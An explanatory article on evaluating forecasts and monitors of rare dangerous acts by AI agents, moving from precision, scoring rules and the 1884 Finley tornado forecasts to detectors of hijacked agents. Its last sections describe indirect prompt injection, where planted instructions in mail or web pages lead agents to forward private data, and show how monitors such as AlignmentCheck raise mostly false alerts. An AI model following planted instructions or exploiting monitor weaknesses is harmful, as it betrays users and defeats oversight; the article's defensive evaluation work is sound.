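# Scoring forecasts of rare dangerous behavior by AI agents

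## What is being forecast, and the basic measures

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a mail client, a web browser or a payment service. Occasionally an agent does something dangerous with these tools, such as deleting a database or sending private data to a stranger because a web page contained a planted instruction. Forecasts of these acts come from people, statistical models and other AI systems, and they are hard to evaluate because the acts are rare.

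Suppose an agent does something dangerous in 1 of every 10,000 tasks. A forecaster that always predicts "safe" is 99.99% accurate but useless, because it never identifies the dangerous task. In *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, Bulgakov and Turchin (2026) show that the accuracy of such a forecaster is one minus the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event occurs. Several common measures, including accuracy, stop being useful as events get rarer, as meteorologists learned from tornado forecasts in the 1880s.

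A forecaster here is anything that gives a probability, a score or a yes/no warning about an event that has not happened yet or that nobody has yet verified. It can be a person, a statistical model or an AI monitor.

### Four forecasting jobs

Many monitors judge runs that are already over. They read the trajectory, which is the full record of an agent's steps on one task, including its tool calls and their results. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studies monitors of this kind. Its detectors look for agents that have started to follow an attacker's instructions, score each finished session once, and pass the suspicious ones to a human analyst. The score comes too late to stop anything the agent did, but it is a forecast in a slightly loose sense, because the detector gives it before anyone has checked what happened.

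A warning partway through a run could still prevent the dangerous act, but it has to rest on less evidence than the full record provides. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a set of 1,000 agent trajectories, tests monitors on such warnings by cutting the record off before the first openly unethical step. The monitor is given only the preparation and has to predict whether such a step will follow.

A company about to release a model needs to forecast how often the model will misbehave in public use, which is a rate across many runs rather than a prediction about one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast such rates at OpenAI for models in ChatGPT. When they later measured the rates for one model, GPT-5.4, automatic graders found disallowed sexual content in about 110 of every 100,000 replies and extremist content in about 5.

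The last task is to put an upper limit on how often a behavior could occur when no test has yet produced it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. A failure that never appears in testing can therefore happen every day after release.

These jobs need different scores because they differ in how many predictions can be checked against outcomes. A monitor that judges trajectories makes thousands of judgments, and an evaluator can compare each with what the agent did. A rate forecast is one number per type of misbehavior per release, so even a large developer collects only a few dozen forecasts. A limit on unseen behavior may never be checked against an outcome unless the behavior turns up and proves the limit wrong.

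### Hits, misses and false alarms

When a forecaster gives yes/no warnings, every case falls into one of four cells. Suppose a monitor reads a million trajectories from the agent above, 100 of which are dangerous. It catches 90 of those and also raises an alert on 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 90 hits | 9,999 false alarms |
| **No alert** | 10 misses | 989,901 correct rejections |

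Statisticians call the same cells true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) lists the measures calculated from them, three of which matter most for rare events.

- Recall is the share of real events that get an alert: hits / (hits + misses). Here it is 90 / 100, or 90%. Medical papers call it sensitivity, and others the true-positive rate.
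- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that get an alert: false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections). Here it is 9,999 / 999,900, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are real events: hits / (hits + false alarms). Here it is 90 / 10,089, or 0.9%.

This monitor flags nine in ten dangerous runs. Its accuracy is 99.0%, lower than the 99.99% of a forecaster that never flags a run. An analyst who reviews the monitor's alerts will open about 111 harmless runs for every dangerous one.

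Most monitors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a score triggers an alert. Lowering the threshold can only add alerts, so recall and the false-positive rate each rise or stay the same. A recall figure therefore means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

### Precision and the base rate

Recall and the false-positive rate each look at one column of the table, so neither depends on how many dangerous cases there are. Precision mixes the columns. Write π for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate. Among N cases there are πN events, and the monitor catches RπN of them. There are (1 − π)N harmless cases, and it raises false alarms on F(1 − π)N. Divide the hits by all the alerts, and N cancels:

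precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Now hold the monitor fixed, with R = 0.9 and F = 0.01, and change only the base rate.

| Base rate | Hits per million cases | False alarms per million cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 90.9% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Across the rows, the hits fall a thousandfold, but the false alarms hardly change because nearly all cases are harmless in every row. The situation in the middle row is common outside agent monitoring. For example, *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) uses the same three numbers for a detector of AI-generated images and gets the same 48%.

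The ratio of hits to false alarms is easier to calculate in one's head than the share of alerts that are real. It equals π / (1 − π) times R / F, so for at least half the alerts to be real, R / F must be at least (1 − π) / π. At a base rate of 1%, that minimum is 99, a figure *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) calculates for tools that try to predict violence by individuals. The monitor in the table falls just short, with an R / F of 90. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the minimum is 9,999, so a monitor with 90% recall could raise only about 9 false alarms per 100,000 harmless tasks, a false-positive rate of 0.009%.

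Using this formula, an evaluator can measure R and F on a test set in which half the trajectories are attacks, then compute precision for the base rate expected in real use. This works if both the dangerous and the harmless cases in real use resemble those in the test. The harmless cases are less likely to, because real users' tasks may include many more hard negatives (harmless cases that look dangerous), which would make F higher than it was in the test.

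### Ranking cases without choosing a threshold

An evaluator who doesn't yet know the threshold can plot recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen real event scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

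AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. Precision depends on the base rate, so AUPRC does too. Saito and Rehmsmeier note that random scores give an AUPRC equal to the base rate. For an event that occurs once in 10,000 cases, the chance level is therefore 0.0001, and an AUPRC of 0.05, though it looks low, is 500 times that level.

An example with five trajectories shows how AUROC and AUPRC differ. Two are dangerous and score 0.9 and 0.4. Three are harmless and score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The dangerous trajectory scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a dangerous and a harmless trajectory, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUPRC is usually approximated by ranking the trajectories from highest to lowest score and averaging the precision at each dangerous one. The precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/3 at the second, so the average is also 0.83. Replacing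 each harmless trajectory with ten copies leaves the AUROC at 0.83, because the share of correctly ordered pairs is the same. But ten harmless trajectories now rank between the two dangerous ones, so the precision at the second falls to 2/12 and the AUPRC to 0.58.

Researchers disagree about whether this makes AUROC misleading for rare events or simply a measure of something else. The disagreement is sharpest over detectors of hijacked agents.

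### Calibration, discrimination and scores for probabilities

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how much this leaves out with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery.

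The basic measures assess two qualities of forecasts, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the extent to which events get higher probabilities than non-events. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 1 in 100 of the cases given a probability of 1% should turn out to be events. A forecaster can have either quality without the other. For example, if 10 of 1,000 tasks are dangerous, a forecaster who gives every task a probability of 1% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone identify the dangerous ones. A forecaster who gives 90% to each dangerous task and 50% to each harmless one discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated, because those probabilities add up to 504 expected dangerous tasks instead of 10.

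The second forecaster is easier to fix, since someone could relabel its 90% as "nearly certain" and its 50% as "nearly impossible", while relabeling will not help the first. But learning how to relabel forecasts requires confirmed events, and rare behavior produces few of them.

A single score can reward both qualities, provided that a forecaster can't expect a better score by stating a probability it doesn't believe. The absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) fails this condition. If a forecaster believes an event has a 1% chance, stating a probability of q gives an expected penalty of 0.01(1 − q) + 0.99q. This is lowest at q = 0, so the forecaster does best by stating 0% instead of 1%.

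A proper scoring rule removes the temptation. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the definition for yes/no events: if the true probability is p, then no other forecast has a lower expected penalty than p itself. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. The two best-known strictly proper rules, for a stated probability q and an outcome y of 1 or 0, are these:

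Brier score = (q − y)²

log score = −ln q if the event happens, −ln(1 − q) if it does not

The evaluator averages each score over all cases, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is named after Brier, who published it in 1950, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). The log score is also called negative log-likelihood. The results below are for the 1,000 tasks above, with the always-"safe" forecaster added as a forecast of 0% for every task.

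| Forecast | AUROC | Mean Brier score | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every task | 0.5 | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| 90% for dangerous tasks, 50% for harmless ones | 1 | 0.248 | 0.687 |
| 0% for every task | 0.5 | 0.0100 | infinite |

Both rules score the forecaster with the perfect ranking far worse than the one who gives every task the base rate of 1%, because 50% is a very bad forecast for each of the 990 harmless tasks. The Brier score barely distinguishes a 0% forecast for every task from a 1% forecast for every task, but the log score gives the 0% forecast an infinite penalty, because ten of the events it ruled out happened. Choosing the right treatment matters most when every probability is small, and *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) examines that case.

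### When nothing has happened yet

None of these measures helps if the tests contain no events. Recall, for example, is undefined because its denominator is zero. We can still use the absence of events to estimate how common they could be.

If an event has probability r in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never occurs is (1 − r)ⁿ. After zero events, the 95% upper bound on r is the rate at which this chance equals 5%. Any higher rate would make a record with no events even less likely. When r is small, the bound is close to −ln(0.05) / n, which is 2.996/n, or about 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three.

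Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They give it for n above 30. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests of AI models. One of Kaur's examples is AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts. If a model produces nothing harmful in response to them, its true rate of harmful responses to prompts of that kind could still be as high as 3/520, or 0.58%.

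Under the rule, a tester needs 30,000 clean tasks to exclude a rate of one dangerous action in 10,000 tasks. Ten thousand clean tasks are poor evidence against that rate, because an agent with that rate would produce them 37% of the time. The 3/n figure is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far below it. A thousand clean queries are consistent with a rate of zero, but also with a rate of 0.3%, which would mean three million failures a day at a billion queries a day.

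The bound assumes that the trials are independent. Ten thousand slight rewordings of one task provide much less evidence than ten thousand independent trials, so the bound computed from them will be too low. The trials also have to resemble real use, as Kaur stresses, or the bound applies only to the test.

The rule also applies to false alarms. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a monitor with 90% recall needs a false-positive rate of about 0.009% for half its alerts to be real. To show that the rate is that low, an evaluator would have to run the monitor on about 33,000 harmless trajectories without a false alarm.

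## Tornado forecasts of 1884: why accuracy fails, and what was tried instead

In July 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of his experimental tornado forecasts. From March to May he had used weather maps to declare conditions "favorable" or "unfavorable" for tornadoes in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, mostly for eight hours at a time. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the 2,803 forecasts into one table. Each "favorable" forecast counts as an alert.

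| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 28 hits | 72 false alarms |
| **No alert** | 23 misses | 2,680 correct rejections |

Finley judged his forecasts by the percentage that were correct, which was (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied that forecasting "no tornado" every time, which requires no weather data, would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2%.

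Finley lost that comparison because too few of his alerts were correct. Compared with staying silent, an alert gains one correct forecast if a tornado comes and loses one if it doesn't, so it improves expected accuracy only when a tornado is more likely than not. Finley's precision was 28%, so his alerts lowered his accuracy. But he clearly knew something about tornadoes, since that precision was about 15 times the base rate of 1.8%, and his recall was 28 / 51, or 55%.

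Finley admitted that his 800 or so reporting stations could not cover the districts, so some of the false alarms in the table may have been tornadoes that nobody reported. Precision varied from 14% in March to 80% for the eight-hour forecasts in May, although the May figure is based on only ten alerts.

### Scores that allow for luck

Gilbert's first alternative leaves out the correct rejections, which are easy to collect when tornadoes are rare:

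critical success index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

For Finley this is 28 / 123, or 0.228. The modern name dates from the 1970s, when meteorologists rediscovered the ratio for at least the second time. Gilbert thought the ratio inadequate because it tends to be higher for common events, whatever the forecaster's skill, so he subtracted the hits expected by chance. With 51 tornadoes in 2,803 cases, 100 random alerts would hit an average of 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8 tornadoes. Subtracting 1.8 from both the top and the bottom of the ratio gives 0.216.

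The logician Charles Sanders Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster makes a share s of the forecasts and that someone guessing at random, who raises alerts at a rate w, makes the rest. Recall is then s + (1 − s)w and the false-positive rate is (1 − s)w. Subtracting the second from the first leaves s:

Peirce score = recall − false-positive rate

Finley's is 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523.

The Heidke score corrects accuracy for luck. Scattering Finley's 100 alerts at random would give about 2,655.6 correct forecasts. Finley had 2,708, which is 52.4 more than random scattering, and a perfect forecaster would have had 147.4 more than random scattering. Finley's score is therefore 52.4 / 147.4, or 0.355. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle published this score in 1888, almost 40 years before Heidke.

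The table below compares Finley with three other forecasters. The last is an invented, bolder forecaster who raises 540 alerts over the same 2,803 cases, with 40 hits and 500 false alarms.

| | Finley | Never alerts | Always alerts | Bolder forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 98.2% | 1.8% | 81.8% |
| Precision | 28% | undefined | 1.8% | 7.4% |
| Recall | 55% | 0% | 100% | 78% |
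| Critical success index | 0.228 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.073 |
| Gilbert's corrected ratio | 0.216 | 0 | 0 | 0.056 |
| Peirce score | 0.523 | 0 | 0 | 0.603 |
| Heidke score | 0.355 | 0 | 0 | 0.106 |

The three scores that allow for luck all give zero to someone who never raises an alert or always does, but they rate the bolder forecaster differently. The Peirce score divides hits by the 51 tornadoes and false alarms by the 2,752 quiet cases, so one extra hit outweighs 53 extra false alarms. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page by Australian weather researchers, notes that this score comes close to recall for rare events. The critical success index and the Heidke score treat a miss and a false alarm as roughly equal mistakes, and they rate Finley much higher than the bolder forecaster. The right choice depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and none of these formulas takes that as an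 input.

People also misread these scores. The odds ratio, hits × correct rejections / (false alarms × misses), is 45 for Finley's forecasts, which means that the odds of a tornado were 45 times as high after an alert as after no alert. CAWCR interprets it as odds of 45 to 1 that an alert would be a hit, but the actual odds were 28 to 72.

Doolittle distrusted the score he had just derived. Removing the effect of chance from percentages that mix tornado forecasts with no-tornado forecasts, he wrote, "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". The climatologist Wladimir Köppen also doubted that any single number would do, and wanted weather services to keep the full table of forecasts and outcomes. This still seems the best advice from the episode, since readers can compute every score above from the table's four counts but can't recover the counts from a single score.

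A score also depends on what counts as one case. When G. E. Curtis checked the forecasts for June 1885, he got a critical success index of 0.21. Including adjacent districts in both the forecasts and the observations raised it to 0.40, though the forecasts issued were the same. Evaluators of AI agents can likewise count each step, task or day of use as one case.

### Scores that fade as events get rarer

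Allowing for luck does not solve everything. *The extreme dependency score* (Stephenson, Casati and colleagues, 2008) describes what happens to the usual scores as the base rate approaches zero. Its example uses 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. The researchers raised the amount of rain that counted as an event, and at each step adjusted the alert threshold so that the number of alerts equaled the number of events.

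Recall fell as the events got rarer. They modeled the fall as a power of the base rate π:

recall ≈ κπ^δ

The constants κ and δ are specific to the forecaster. Random guessing gives δ = 1, and a smaller δ means that recall falls more slowly. The table below shows a made-up forecaster with κ = 1 and δ = 1/4 that issues as many alerts as there are events. The last column is an index defined below.

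| Base rate | Recall | Accuracy | Critical success index | Peirce score | Odds ratio | EDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.316 | 98.6% | 0.188 | 0.309 | 66 | 0.62 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.100 | 99.98% | 0.053 | 0.100 | 1,234 | 0.60 |
| 1 in a million | 0.032 | 99.9998% | 0.016 | 0.032 | 33,722 | 0.60 |

As the event becomes rarer, accuracy goes to 1, the critical success index, Peirce score and Heidke score go to 0, and the odds ratio grows without limit. Stephenson and colleagues show that this happens to any forecaster who does better than chance but whose recall shrinks toward 0. A good forecaster and a mediocre one therefore end up with nearly the same scores. Forecasting probabilities doesn't avoid the problem, because the Brier score of a calibrated forecaster also goes to 0.

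For agents, it matters why events become rarer. A stricter definition, such as a higher threshold for heavy rain, makes events rarer and may also make them harder to forecast. The same kind of event can also happen less often. If a monitor's recall stays at 90% and its false-positive rate at 1%, its Peirce score is 0.89 at every base rate, but its critical success index drops from 0.45 at a base rate of 1 in 100 to 0.009 at 1 in 10,000.

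*Extremal Dependence Indices* (Ferro and Stephenson, 2011) clears up a common confusion about base-rate independence. It calls a measure base-rate independent if the measure can be computed from recall and the false-positive rate alone. Such a measure is unaffected by changes in how often the event happens, but it may still shrink when the definition of the event changes. Recall, for example, is base-rate independent, yet it can fall to zero as the definition becomes stricter.

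### Extremal dependence indices

Stephenson and colleagues proposed measuring how fast recall falls as events become rarer, instead of recall itself. Their extreme dependency score is 2 ln π / ln(πR) − 1, where π is the base rate and R is recall. At Eskdalemuir it settled at about 0.65 for the forecasts of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, and at 0.35 for a forecast that the next six hours will repeat the last six. The formula does not include false alarms, so a forecaster who raises an alert for every case has a recall of 1 and gets a perfect score.

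Ferro and Stephenson fixed this by replacing the base rate with the false-positive rate F. The result is the extremal dependence index (EDI):

EDI = (ln F − ln R) / (ln F + ln R)

They also give a symmetric version, SEDI, which keeps the same value if someone swaps the labels "event" and "non-event":

SEDI = (ln F − ln R − ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − R)) / (ln F + ln R + ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − R))

The EDI and SEDI both range from −1 to 1, with 0 for random guessing. For Finley's forecasts, F is 72 / 2,752 = 0.0262 and R is 0.549, so ln F = −3.643 and ln R = −0.600. The EDI is (−3.643 + 0.600) / (−3.643 − 0.600) = 0.72, and the SEDI is 0.75.

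Weather forecasters use these indices. In *Evaluation of SPC Outlooks using the Symmetric Extremal Dependency Index*, Hitchens and Brooks (2014) applied the symmetric index to storm outlooks from the US Storm Prediction Center. In *The Extremal Dependence Index (EDI)*, Odak, Perić and Lozuk (2026), of Croatia's weather service, consider using the EDI for more than rare events.

Finley's EDI of 0.72 is only illustrative, because Ferro and Stephenson want forecasts recalibrated first so that there are as many alerts as events. Finley raised 100 alerts for 51 tornadoes, and nobody can recalibrate a bare yes-or-no forecast. Without this step, the bolder forecaster with 500 false alarms gets an EDI of 0.75, higher than Finley's. A monitor that produces scores is easier to recalibrate because the evaluator can move the threshold, but the evaluator must know roughly how many events there were.

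Small counts also cause problems for both scores. The SEDI is undefined if any of the four cells is zero, and the EDI equals 1 whenever there are hits but no misses, however many false alarms there are. In the middle row of the table above, a million cases would contain 100 events and 10 hits. The EDI would be 0.60, with a 95% margin of about ±0.08 by Ferro and Stephenson's formula for the standard error. That margin is tolerable, but few people who study dangerous agents have 100 confirmed events.

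Alerts can be unusable even when the EDI is high. The top and bottom rows have nearly the same EDI, but 68% of the alerts in the top row are false. In the bottom row, precision equals recall, so 97% are false. The EDI compares how well forecasters maintain their skill as events get rarer, but an operator also needs precision to decide whether the alerts are worth reading.

### The forecaster's dilemma

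Every score so far uses all the cases, but the public often starts judging forecasters only after a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists won their final acquittal in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites the trial as an example of a general problem. If people check forecasts only when disaster has struck, always predicting disaster is a worthwhile strategy.

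Suppose 10 of 10,000 agent tasks are dangerous. A careful forecaster gives a 5% chance of danger to 200 tasks, including all 10 dangerous ones, and 0% to the rest. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated. An alarmist gives 100% to every task.

| Mean Brier score | Careful forecaster | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 dangerous tasks only | 0.9025 | 0 |
| All 10,000 tasks | 0.00095 | 0.999 |

Someone who looked only at the ten incidents would conclude that the careful forecaster had badly underestimated the danger each time. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* describes the same bias in shops, where a manager asks about the demand forecast when the strawberries sell out before noon.

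*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that sorting cases by outcome is enough to bias the evaluation, even when the forecasts are calibrated. Sorting them by forecast avoids this bias. Of the 200 tasks given a 5% forecast, ten were dangerous, which matches the forecast.

Giving dangerous cases extra weight causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose an evaluator multiplies the Brier or log score by a weight v when the event happens and by 1 when it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is p then gets the best expected score by stating

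q = vp / (vp + 1 − p)

With p = 1% and v = 99, the best forecast is 50%, so the weighted score is no longer proper. As v grows, the best forecast approaches 100%, which is also the best forecast on a test set that contains only attacks.

Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the dilemma with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part, which accounted for a third of the variance, and an unpredictable part. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part and the correct spread around it. The "unconditional" forecaster knew only the long-run distribution. The "extremist" knew as much as the perfect forecaster but shifted every forecast upward by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcome.

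They scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to forecasts of quantities. It adds up the squared errors of the stated probabilities that the outcome will be at most z, over all thresholds z. Lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
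| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

When forecasts are scored only on the highest outcomes, the extremist scores better than the perfect forecaster. The effect disappears when the outcome is highly predictable, because the perfect forecaster then predicts most of the extremes. Dangerous acts by agents are probably closer to the unpredictable end.

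Real forecasts of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011 showed a similar reversal. The model with the best overall scores did worse than a simpler one when Lerch and colleagues scored only the most extreme tenth or so of the quarters. On those quarters, all four models seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than within the same quarter, which makes little sense.

### Weighted scores and their limits

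The last column of the table shows the threshold-weighted CRPS, which fixes this problem and again puts the extremist last. It assigns weights to the thresholds z before anyone knows the outcome, and it scores every case. With all the weight on thresholds above 1.64, it measures how well a forecaster answers questions such as "will the outcome exceed 2?" Quiet cases count because the right answer for them is no.

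An evaluator could use this weighting to score forecasts of how much money an agent loses or how many files it deletes. A yes/no event has only one threshold, so the weighting changes nothing and the remedy is to score all the cases.

The perfect and unconditional forecasters score almost the same in that column, 0.018 and 0.019. Lerch and colleagues found that statistical tests based on weighted scores were generally no better at identifying the superior forecast than tests based on ordinary scores, and could be worse at very high thresholds. If no outcome in the sample reaches the threshold, as would happen to a developer whose tests found no dangerous behavior, the forecaster who gave the extreme region the lowest probability gets the best score, even if that probability is far too low.

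Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019) raise a deeper objection in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*. They prove that, for any weighting, a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. The score is still proper, but the true distribution's advantage can be too small to detect.

Under their formula for the ordinary CRPS, forecasting the true distribution gives an expected score of 0.58 when the tail is mildly heavy. A forecast that halves both the scale and the heaviness of the tail gets 0.68, and one that multiplies both by 1.6 gets 0.67. These two forecasts assign very different probabilities to extreme events, yet their scores are almost equal. Rankings can also change with the threshold, so the evaluator should fix it in advance to prevent forecasters from choosing a flattering one afterwards.

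Taillardat and colleagues propose studying the whole distribution of scores on extreme outcomes instead of the average. Their index is 0 for a forecaster who knows only long-run frequencies, and higher values mean more information about extremes. But in their simulation, which used a million scores per forecaster, an extremist forecaster got the highest value, and they had to exclude it because it was uncalibrated. Their objection to averages is convincing, but their replacement needs calibrated forecasts and many extreme outcomes, and evaluators of rare agent behavior seldom have either.

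## Detecting hijacked AI agents: good rankings, mostly false alerts

Most of Finley's alerts were wrong, even though his accuracy was 96.6%. Detectors of hijacked AI agents can likewise have a high AUROC when most of their alerts are wrong. Abbasi and colleagues tested such detectors in October 2026 at the low attack rates a security team might face.

An agent's language model chooses a tool call, reads the text the tool returns, and then chooses the next call. Anyone who can write part of that text, for example by emailing the user or editing a web page, can plant an instruction in it. The model does not reliably distinguish data from instructions, so it may pursue the planted goal instead of the user's. An agent summarizing an inbox might then forward private messages to a stranger. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection.

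*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) cites tests in which simple planted instructions diverted web agents in up to 86% of cases, although the agents completed the attacker's full goal in at most 16%. Both figures are shares of attacked sessions, so the base rate of hijacks also depends on how many sessions contain a planted instruction. If 1 session in 1,000 contains one and 10% of those attacks succeed, the base rate is 1 in 10,000 sessions.

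### Test sets full of attacks

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agent trajectories. In the test sets that included both normal and anomalous cases, attacks or other anomalies made up 16.5% to 86.3% of cases, and no evaluation varied that share. Only four reported a measure that covers all thresholds, such as AUROC. Six did not test on data from a second benchmark or source. The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed some detectors.

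Precision figures from such different test sets can't be compared. A detector with a recall of 0.771 and a false-positive rate of 0.192 would have a precision of 44% at the lowest attack share in the audit and 96% at the highest. A security team would learn little from either figure, because successful hijacks are probably a small and unknown share of its sessions.

### The data, the detectors and their thresholds

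Most of the new tests use AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic trajectories generated by the language model Llama 3.3 70B. The trajectories cover agents working in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine.

| Kind of trajectory | Number | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 5,536 | The agent follows a planted instruction |
| Failed attack | 1,500 | The agent reads a planted instruction and resists it |
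| Hard negative | 1,500 | Legitimate content resembles an attack |
| Benign | 4,000 | The agent does an ordinary task |

*DriftNet* (2026), which trains a detector on this data, gives two examples of hard negatives: a genuine security warning that arrives by email, and an audit address inside the user's own domain. Pinjari and Saint-Germain used a language model to screen the labels and found that the hard negatives fooled it, so they also audited 1,200 trajectories by hand. *DriftNet* puts the share of correct labels at 99.6%, which is good enough for a test set in which almost half the cases are attacks. But if 1 in 10,000 sessions in real use were hijacked, and 0.4% of harmless sessions were mislabeled as hijacks, the wrong labels would outnumber real hijacks 40 to 1.

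The attacks also vary. In a full hijack, every later step serves the attacker. In a partial hijack, the agent obeys for one or two steps and then recovers. In a delayed hijack, it acts on the attacker's instruction several steps after reading it. Pinjari and Saint-Germain's simple baseline, a logistic regression on surface features, caught 88.0% of the full hijacks, 8.2% of the partial ones and 23.1% of the delayed ones. Its overall recall of 55.4% therefore depends on the benchmark's mix of attacks.

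The second benchmark, AgentDojo, supplies recorded runs of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Abbasi and colleagues used 2,294 compromised runs and 392 benign ones, and scored 4,987 unsuccessful attacks separately.

They trained several kinds of detector:

- The behavior detector is a logistic regression on ten features that don't name any tool, such as the number of steps and the share of calls that send, delete or transfer something.
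- The combined detector adds counts of how often the agent called each tool.
- The sequence detector is a small neural network that reads the tool calls in order, along with the ten behavior features.
- The text detector weighs the words and word pairs in the full record, including the planted instruction.
- The step-embedding detector is a reimplementation of DriftNet. It converts the text of each step into numbers with a ready-made language encoder.

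They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta's LlamaFirewall toolkit, without training it. For each step, the monitor gives a language model the original request and everything the agent has done so far, and the model judges whether the newest step serves an aim that did not come from the user. They ran it once with the open model Llama 3.3 70B and once with the commercial model Claude Sonnet 5.5.

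Each trained detector used a fixed threshold, set at the score that 80% of the attacked training trajectories reached. Choosing the best threshold on the test set would have required labels that no operator has in advance. Recall with a fixed threshold can miss the 80% target on new data, and the sequence detector's recall fell to 68.2%.

### A precision of 7.6%

The main test set held 831 attacked trajectories and 825 harmless ones (600 benign and 225 hard negatives). The combined detector had an AUROC of 0.879. At its threshold, it flagged 77.1% of the attacked trajectories and 19.2% of the harmless ones, so about 80% of its alerts on this test set were for attacked trajectories.

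Now suppose that 2% of sessions are hijacked:

precision = (0.02 × 0.771) / (0.02 × 0.771 + 0.98 × 0.192) = 0.0154 / 0.2036 = 0.076

In 1,000 sessions, an analyst would get about 204 alerts, 15 real and 188 false, or 12.2 false alerts for each real one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, 0.4% of alerts would be real.

At a 2% attack rate, at least half the alerts are real only if recall is at least 49 times the false-positive rate. The combined detector's recall is 4 times its false-positive rate, and the sequence detector's is 15 times. The table gives the results for the main detectors. AlignmentCheck's rows use its own decision rule, which flags a trajectory if any step looks suspicious.

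| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 294 |
| Combined | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 203 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 58 |
| Text | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | at least 77% | 15 |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 233 |
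| AlignmentCheck, Claude | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% | 324 |

The text detector's near-perfect score depends on how the benchmark was made. Even taken at face value, zero false alarms on 825 harmless trajectories only rules out false-positive rates above about 0.4%. If a detector had that rate, about 2% of its alerts would be correct at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

### Axelsson's warning about intrusion detection

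This problem had come up in computer security a quarter of a century earlier. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a site with a few dozen computers that log a million audit records a day. If there are two intrusions a day and each leaves traces in ten records, 2 in 100,000 of the records show signs of an intrusion, which is the base rate.

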